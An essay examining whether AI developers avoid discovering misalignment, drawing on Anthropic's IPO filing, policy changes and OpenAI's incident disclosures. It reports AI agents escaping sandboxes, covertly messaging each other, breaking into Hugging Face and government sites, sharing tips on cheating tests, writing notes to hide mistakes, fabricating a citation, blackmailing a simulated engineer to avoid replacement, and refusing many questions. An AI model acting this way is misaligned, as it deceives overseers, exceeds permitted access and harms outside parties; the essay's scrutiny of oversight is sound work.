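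This is also one heavy user's impression, formed on difficult tasks and long unsupervised runs. The researcher expects that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming see much less of this behavior. Developers could also find some of it without a determined search, because when asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not.

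Other behavior will be harder to draw out. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Still, this warning concerns something Anthropic's researchers had already observed.

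In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarizes the report. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, but the accounts are consistent with what Anthropic told its investors.

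Misalignment can go unnoticed if developers don't look for it, though this depends on the behavior. A developer gains most from not looking when a serious search would expose a problem that a casual one would miss. If no existing test could expose the problem, skipping the tests doesn't help the developer avoid discovering it.

### What findings have cost

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI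 Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has launched products before.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, which customers would have liked. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If the same persistence makes the model both finish tasks and exceed its scope, OpenAI cannot train away one behavior without risking the other, so acting on a finding of this kind can make the product less valuable as well as delay it.

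OpenAI's loss was limited, since it kept the underlying model, went on refining it, and has since published a system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The episode also counts against the idea that developers avoid looking for misalignment, because OpenAI ran the tests and gave up a launch over a bad result. However, Jain described the bar as particularly high for models released to users, so a model used only by OpenAI's own staff may not have to meet it.

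Earlier that month, during training, an OpenAI agent had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all runs involving tools for its most capable models, including training and evaluation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* cites a Washington Post report that the training pause would last until OpenAI was confident that it had better safeguards. Finding this problem therefore temporarily stopped some evaluations that might have found others.

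Neither company has said what such delays cost, but the sums at stake are large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A delayed launch does not stop sales of existing models, but Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed. He partly blames customers' dislike of several Claude models at a time when GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on customers' usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. Anthropic therefore can't easily afford to fall a few months behind its competitors.

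A company that lists its stock takes on duties that depend on what it knows. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains that any company selling shares to the public must tell investors about the risks it faces. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived a shareholders' lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had discovered a security flaw in its Google+ social network, kept quiet about it, and told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The judges reasoned that a warning about something that *might* happen can mislead investors if it already has. A developer that has never checked whether its model sabotages work can honestly describe sabotage as only a possibility, while one that has confirmed it would be taking a legal risk by doing so.

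The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that a stock market listing makes it risky for a company to be candid about the dangers of its AI. If the company describes the danger as its own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers and short sellers can quote the filing. If it plays the danger down, an employee who has spoken publicly may contradict it. So a listing doesn't always reward silence, especially when staff are willing to talk. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price for the first time on the day Axios published its report, but there is no evidence that the report caused the fall.

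### How Anthropic changed what a finding commits it to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model reached a level before the protections were ready, so finding that a model had reached one could halt the company's own work. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first aim was to create "forcing functions". He hoped that a company that had promised not to proceed without certain protections would hurry to build them.

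The levels described what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, not whether it was misaligned. But the promise worked much like GM's five-day deadline, because it took effect only when Anthropic declared that a model had reached a level. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for the rewrite. Declaring a higher level would have meant very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to.

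Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down to build protections while other developers did not, less responsible companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 without the language that implied a pause. Some protections that the company had promised to adopt on its own, including security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had.

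Under the new policy, Anthropic mainly has to publish and explain when it makes a finding. It added a category for "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with extensive access to sensitive assets could manipulate how the company trains or deploys its successors. If a model reaches the threshold for this category, Anthropic will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors the model. Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, which applied to a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. It had promised that if a model reached that threshold, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If a model reaches it, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant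 goals in its published plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

In return, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its released models and any internal ones it judges to pose significant extra risk, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Anthropic can now say that the risk is too high and continue anyway, so it has less reason to avoid reaching that conclusion. In September it raised its published estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, which is consistent with that, but the incidents it cited had made the old estimate hard to defend under any policy.

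Williams and Freund accept that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown governments how serious the danger was more forcefully than a report can. But they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused. An escape clause let it relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without them. Using that clause would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. On balance, they prefer a company that is honest about what it will do.

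Other critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one person reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and had expected fundamental changes. Another commenter objected that a company has not committed itself to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time.

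That objection also makes the old incentive look weaker, since a company that can rewrite its promise doesn't need to avoid the finding that triggers it. But Anthropic took the incentive seriously enough to cite it as a reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 8, according to the policy's list of changes.

### Ways of looking less hard

A developer makes most of the decisions about its own search for misalignment. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Williams and Freund compare its new reports to a company grading its own homework, because Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the published version. An outsider must review a report only if Anthropic decides it has made significant cuts and the model is "highly capable", which is a very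 high bar.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with a say in how the company runs. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A developer with this much control can run a test and still learn less from it by putting little effort into elicitation. For example, it could run thousands of audits in which the AI judges have only a general instruction to look for problems. Redwood's experience suggests that such judges would miss cheating that a more specific instruction would have caught. The risk grows when the model under review arranges the review. Redwood's researcher noticed that models sometimes gave their reviewers instructions that led to much less critical reviews.

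The tasks and models a developer chooses to test also affect how much misbehavior it finds. Redwood found most of the misbehavior on large, open-ended tasks whose results were hard to check, so a developer that mainly tests short programming tasks with a clear right answer would see little of it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it poses significant risks beyond those of the public models, although a spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

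A late test can find a problem without leaving time to act on it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks before its planned launch, when acting on a bad result is most expensive. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. An early check, like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview before staff began using the model, leaves more time to fix any problems.

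A developer can use evaluation awareness selectively. It can dismiss bad behavior by saying the model knew the scenario wasn't real, but when the model behaves well, it can report a low rate of bad behavior and say little about whether the model recognized the test. UK AISI accepted that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of the simulation might have influenced some of its behavior, but still counted its attacks as failures to follow instructions. A developer that wanted a better result could have excluded those runs.

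Misalignment is hardest to detect when the developer trains away its visible symptoms. Suppose a model learns to cheat during training, and the developer notices the cheating in its tests and adjusts the training until the tests no longer detect it. The adjustment may have removed the cheating, or it may have produced a model that cheats only in situations the tests don't cover. The test results are the same in both cases, so the developer releases the model without knowing which one occurred.

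Redwood's researcher worries that companies already choose training methods in roughly this way, because they keep the methods whose models behave best in use. The most dangerous result would be a *schemer*, a model that behaves well now in order to gain power later, though other kinds of model would also pass this selection. The researcher thinks the danger might be reduced by *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to take forbidden ones.

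Teams that want to find misalignment also do all of these things. They run short of time, test what they know how to test, and fix the problems they can see. The third premise requires only that the developer makes these choices. There is seldom evidence to show whether someone made them to avoid finding misalignment.

A developer can also prevent such evidence from existing, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that companies in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress documentation unless the law requires them to document dangers and lets outsiders examine the documents. They quote legal advice published on FindLaw in 2016, which gives the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible liability in a design, thinking this is helpful. The email may later implicate the company in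 a lawsuit.

Their example of such a lawsuit is *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown this before the car went on sale, and a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. Ford had to pay because it sold the car despite the test results, and Meta's critics make the same argument about the verdicts against Meta.

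Casper and colleagues also warn that voluntary disclosure can mislead when companies reveal only what reflects well on them. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on how its choices had led to the behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose far more than Microsoft did then, including results that embarrass them, so they do not generally refuse to write things down. But a developer could still record what its tests found and leave out what its staff suspected.

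In reply to Axios, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Both statements concern what the companies would do after finding a problem. Anthropic has also argued that wider outside review of its reports is not feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them.

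People outside the company can also discover misalignment. Customers may notice problems while using the models, independent researchers publish what they find, and the victims of a break-in may notice it before the developer does. A developer that neglects to search may therefore still learn of a problem from someone else, but usually after release.

### Who bears the harm

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Victims would bear whatever the company and its insurers could not pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing describes the risks to shareholders but gives little information about the risks to everyone else. He wants a second kind of prospectus for those risks,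 which securities law does not require because it exists to protect investors.

A developer that misses misalignment can also harm its competitors. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. If so, the developer responsible bears only part of the commercial damage, which gives each developer a reason to search less than would be best for the industry as a whole and to hope that the others search more.

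But a misaligned model can harm its developer before anyone else. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behavior inside the company could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into later models. CBS News reports that Anthropic expects flaws passed from one model to another to be difficult to detect or remedy. These flaws would harm the developer, though perhaps years after the managers who skipped a test had received their bonuses.

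### Reasons to look anyway

The most obvious objection is that a misaligned model is a worse product. Customers don't want an assistant that invents figures or pretends to have finished a task. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three commercial incentives for safety research: usefulness, reputation and regulation. Its example of usefulness is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it for safety, and it also made models more helpful.

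Redwood's researcher largely agrees about behavior that customers notice, and put the chance that the problems in question would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and that they would virtually disappear at about 45%. The researcher was much more pessimistic about tasks on which experts often disagree and no program can check the answer, and doubted, without much certainty, that commercial incentives would be enough there. GPT-6.1 Astra shows another weakness in the objection. It was better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its limits, and many customers might have accepted that trade-off.

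Developers also employ people to find misalignment, many of whom want to find it. Some of Axios's sources wanted their companies to stop training new models. Anthropic's staff can report violations of its policy anonymously, and most of them can read its Risk Reports in full, so hiding a known problem would be difficult because many employees would have to stay quiet. This does less to stop managers from giving a test three days instead of three weeks. Meta also hired researchers to study harm, but its managers still decided which studies to continue. Employees told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and managers out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

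Disclosure could benefit a developer if it earned enough trust. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract talented staff and customers. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company in large part to help the world benefit from AI and avoid its dangers, so they would lose more than most if customers thought them careless. The benefit depends on whether customers can tell a thorough search from a superficial one. They can for visible behavior, since anyone who uses a model every day can compare it with its system card, as Redwood's researcher did. For a behavior that appears once in several hundred runs, or only when the model thinks nobody is testing it, customers have to take the developer's word.

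Developers also share the danger. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anyone who believes that can't expect the harm to fall only on strangers. Whether the belief makes him search harder depends on what he expects his rivals to do. If Anthropic found serious misalignment and stopped, and a less careful company then took the lead, the danger might not decrease at all. Anthropic itself used this argument to justify abandoning its implied promise to pause. The argument weakens the case for stopping after a finding, but not the case for looking, because a developer that plans to continue still needs to know what to fix. The race gives it a reason to prefer tests that lead to quick fixes over tests that could lead to a long delay.

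The objection that weak tests reflect a young science is harder to judge. Delaney and colleagues examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models on human feedback, and 19 were about reading a model's internal workings. Only three were about whether models seek power, and one was about *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to test safety techniques. Delaney and colleagues concluded that companies had little incentive to do more work with model organisms.

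These counts fit the view that companies neglect research without commercial value, but they also fit the view that the field had barely begun. They are also out of date. Anthropic has since tested automated auditors on models with planted behaviors, which is the kind of work the report expected companies to neglect. A developer's response to a better test would more clearly distinguish avoidance from immature science. OpenAI developed such a test, deployment simulation, and published the results. A developer that knew of such a method, could afford it and kept using scenarios that its models recognized would have a much weaker excuse.

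### Which kinds of misalignment the argument fits

The second and third premises hold fairly well for every kind of misalignment, though some findings would hurt the developer much more than others. Whether the first and fourth hold depends much more on what the model does.

If a model leaves programming tasks unfinished and claims otherwise, users soon notice and can switch to a competitor, so the developer loses money by not looking for the problem. The incentive not to look is stronger when the work is hard to check, such as a legal argument or a piece of safety research. The customer may never discover the fault, and the harm may appear only when somebody relies on the work. The developer still has some reason to look, because it uses its own models for such work.

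Developers have an incentive not to check whether a model exceeds its authority, because the victims can be strangers and a fix may make the model less persistent and therefore less useful. But victims of a break-in can find the traces it leaves, and at least one developer has overcome the incentive. OpenAI gave up a launch when its own tests found this behavior.

All four premises hold for a model that has hidden aims, or that sabotages its developer's work only when it thinks nobody is testing it. A casual search would miss the problem, and a confirmed case might lead to a long pause because nobody knows of a reliable fix. The developer also decides whether the tests are realistic enough to reveal the problem, and much of the harm could fall on people who have never used the model. As Musheno reads the research, no study has demonstrated a lasting objective of this kind in a released model.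 That may be because no released model has one, or because developers have not looked hard enough.

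## What developers have found, when, and who noticed first

A developer that wanted to avoid finding misalignment would run easy tests, keep bad results to itself and learn of most incidents from others. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than any other developers, and their record fits that description in some ways and contradicts it in others.

### Looking and publishing

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most simulated settings, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help a simulated user plan an attack or make drugs. Every model except o3 flattered users or went along with their delusions to some degree, and every model tried at least occasionally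 to blackmail its simulated operator. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models avoided inventing answers in a test of factual accuracy, but did so by refusing up to 70% of the questions.

Each company let a competitor look for faults in its products and publish them, which a company trying to avoid learning about them would not do. But the models were already on sale, so a bad result could embarrass a company but not delay a launch. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against willful blindness, because the company made a real sacrifice to act on that finding.

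Developers now also routinely publish rates of misbehavior. Mills (2026), in the Axios story *Scoop*, cites the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. The model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running tests, in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests with tasks that no model could solve without escaping.

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the framework covers any behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, but doesn't require OpenAI to publish every odd output. Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company,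 and decide whether to publish.

The deadlines depend on how these staff classify the case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, have no fixed deadline, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Security or legal obligations can delay the details of any report. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

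So OpenAI's staff make every decision about what qualifies. The fixed deadlines also don't cover the worst cases. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A manager who wanted to postpone a report would only have to argue that the case was complicated. GM's five-day deadline similarly never began while its staff classed a stall as an inconvenience. The framework is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so OpenAI would face only some embarrassment for missing a deadline.

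Still, a company with no interest in looking for misalignment would probably not have published the findings in the six reports. An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra had to summarize its work periodically to continue a long task. In 27 summaries it wrote itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints, including one to "feel no obligation to be subservient." GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training about hiding its mistakes, such as "Be transparent only if asked." In another case, a model had correctly worked out a list of large lakes. When the user asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The remaining reports concern the invented earnings figures, agents that used an internal software store as a message board, and agents that shared a workbook through public websites although their instructions limited them to local files.

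OpenAI did not publish quickly. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of August 9 for the summaries, July 9 for the notes about hiding mistakes, and May 25 for the earnings figures and the lakes. The delays before publication were 38, 69 and 114 days, or about 27, 48 and 79 business days, compared with the 6 or 12 business days that OpenAI now promises. ITPro quotes OpenAI as explaining that it often waited until it could collect several cases in one report or add them to a new model's system card. That explanation is plausible and rather ordinary, and it means the timing depended on OpenAI's convenience.

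### When OpenAI knew about Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to write a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on the sandbox to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents, which are models working by themselves with tools, got stuck on these tasks and went looking for the answers online. Most already had the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which it did not.

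Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and told law enforcement. On July 16 it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous AI system, and admitted that it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the model was its own.

Published accounts differ on when OpenAI knew, but they are compatible because OpenAI learned different things at different times. Little information was available in late July, as the title of Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* indicates. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the discovery to July 19 and 20. OpenAI's August 26 technical report on the incident describes warnings that began in May.

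On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory, the internal store from which agents download software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team observed both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

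On June 27 a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and on July 5 responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

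The next day, agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt their message board by writing messages in folder names. They got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. On July 17, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. The alert that started its investigation on July 19 concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned it had already cancelled two because of the break-in.

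By late May, OpenAI knew that its agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. By July 5 it knew that they had taken over an internal system. It learned only on July 20 that they had probably attacked another company, and it told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. Nothing suggests that it delayed disclosing the probable attack. The 46 days between May 26 and July 11 are harder to excuse. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could have" instead of "should have".

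### Incidents that came out later

The Hugging Face attack also prompted other companies to check. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Anthropic's review found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the cases on July 30, that the tests dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic published within about two weeks of starting to look, but up to three months had passed before it looked, and it might not have done so then without OpenAI's incident.

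Outside researchers published one case before OpenAI did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI's agents had been using it to exchange tips on cheating in the company's tests. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

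The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. Fortune (2026) relays a claim that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the claim was about executives. It did not explain what it had known or when. It described the wiki as similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such things.

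By September 24 the public also knew that OpenAI's agents had breached the Australian government's Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked OpenAI to explain why there had been several breaches, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with American government sites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI did not regard any of these interactions as a breach.

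The dates in the table are in 2026 unless another year is given. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts named above.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed, and by whom | Affected party told | Made public | From noticing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents build a message board and reach the internet | From May 12 | About May 26, an OpenAI team | No outside party identified | August 26 | About 3 months |
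| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | By July 16, Hugging Face; July 20, OpenAI | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | 1 day for OpenAI |
| Three organizations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Late July, Anthropic's own review | — | July 30 | About 2 weeks at most |
| German wiki | — | OpenAI, weeks before publication, according to Reuters; separately, outside researchers | — | September 4 by the researchers; September 5 by OpenAI | Weeks, if Reuters is right |
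| Australian government website | — | — | — | By September 24 | — |
| Model tells itself to ignore its constraints | — | August 9, OpenAI | No outside party | September 16 | 38 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writes notes to hide mistakes | — | July 9, OpenAI | No outside party | September 16 | 69 days |
| Invented earnings figures and exposed API key | — | May 25, OpenAI | — | September 16 | 114 days |
| Files uploaded to create a citation | From October 2025 | May 25, OpenAI | — | September 16 | 114 days |
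| Workbook shared through public sites | April | — | — | September 16 | At least 4 months after it happened |

The message board was also one of the six reports in September, but OpenAI had already described it in August. The earliest upload was in October 2025. OpenAI found the behavior about seven months later, and the public heard of it about four months after that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed misalignment months after it occurred.

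### What the delays say about motive

A delay before anyone notices a problem can be a sign that the developer made little effort to search for it, which is relevant to willful blindness. A delay between noticing a problem and disclosing it can show reluctance to tell, which is a separate issue. Willful blindness also requires that somebody suspected the truth, and dates can't show whether anyone did.

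Anthropic's case is the simplest. Its tests were misconfigured from April, and its staff apparently believed that the models had no internet access. If they had no reason to doubt this, their ignorance was innocent or at worst negligent. One review found three cases, so an earlier review would probably have found some of them too. But Anthropic did search for problems when it had a specific reason to expect them, and the doctrine punishes people for avoiding such a search.

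OpenAI's position in June was different because its staff had the evidence. The people on call on June 27 knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, and they let the run continue. They may have seen this as a security nuisance in a test that was itself about hacking. Someone may also have considered the drawbacks of stopping an evaluation, but OpenAI has published no reason for the advice.

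The information also did not reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July 5 outage did not realize that a message board existed or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had found it again in June. Pooling what these people knew, as the court pooled employees' knowledge in *Bank of New England*, would still not show a decision to avoid knowing. Even a good alignment team needs a way to reach the people who can stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to such signs and who can halt a run, and it has paused some training.

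OpenAI also had software that scanned models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the ExploitGym evaluations. It did run the software on many training runs and on most of the coding work its models did for staff. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the system using what it learned from the incident. But even a weaker monitor would have had dozens of plain statements to detect, such as one agent's remark that the collective was "clearly infrastructure hacking." The gap looks like an oversight, because a company avoiding knowledge of its models' reasoning would not have monitored so much of their other work. It was still a serious oversight, because OpenAI had removed the other safeguards in these evaluations.

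If Reuters is right, the wiki case is the worst for OpenAI, but it would be a case of concealment rather than willful blindness. It matters here because it could lead managers and engineers to expect leadership to withhold bad news, which would give them less reason to look for more.

None of these incidents involves a test that somebody cancelled for fear of the result. This is weaker evidence in the developers' favor than it sounds, because the table lists only incidents that somebody found. If a manager had called off a larger test in May and no victim had noticed the behavior, the incident would not be in the table.

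### Why counts mislead

On September 26, 2026, Mills reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Other outlets repeated the claim within a day or two, but all relied on Axios, so their stories don't confirm it.

The figure covers successful and failed attempts by models to bypass guardrails, escape sandboxes, take over websites or avoid monitors. Some of these took place in tests where researchers were deliberately provoking the behavior, and most are not known to have done any harm. Mills also explains that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents. The total may be alarming or routine, depending on how many incidents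 took place outside tests, and the sources did not give Axios that number.

Comparing developers by the number of cases they find can make a careless developer look better than a careful one. That number is roughly the number of runs a developer examines, times the rate at which its model misbehaves, times the share of misbehavior its monitors catch. If a careful developer examines a million runs of a model that misbehaves in 1% of them, and its monitors catch 80% of cases, it finds 8,000. If a careless developer examines 20,000 runs of a model that misbehaves in 3% of them, and its monitors catch 30% of cases, it finds 180.

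The careless developer's model is three times worse, yet its list is 44 times shorter. If a developer examined nothing, it would have nothing to report, and a naive reader would conclude that its model was the safest. Dividing by the number of runs does not solve the problem, because the careful developer finds misbehavior in 0.8% of its runs and the careless one in 0.9%, which makes the two models look about equally safe. To see the real difference, a reader would need to know how much misbehavior each set of monitors misses.

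The same problem affects comparisons of one developer's figures over time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI improved its monitors and rechecked millions of recorded runs. If it finds far more misbehavior in the autumn of 2026 than it did in the spring, the reason may only be that it looked harder. A comparison is sound when the search stays the same. OpenAI applied one set of monitors to successive stages of a single training run and found that attempts to probe its infrastructure and unauthorized messages between agents both became more frequent. This suggests that the model itself was changing. OpenAI has cautioned that its six reports describe individual cases and do not show how common misalignment is.

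Some misbehavior is also easier to detect than the rest. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses models that escaped a sandbox and then announced that they had finished the task, in one case by submitting their code to a public project. He notes that models may also escape for other reasons, and that nobody would then find out. A list of only the announced escapes would overstate how candid misbehaving models are.

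### Was candor punished?

Developers would have even less incentive to look for misalignment if the public blamed them for what they disclosed. The best-known test of whether the public does this is the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025. One scenario resembled Anthropic's experiment with the executive's emails, but the target was an engineer involved in replacing the model. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. The card also reported that when researchers gave the model powerful tools, told it to take initiative and simulated serious wrongdoing by its user, it sometimes locked the user out of systems and emailed journalists and the police.

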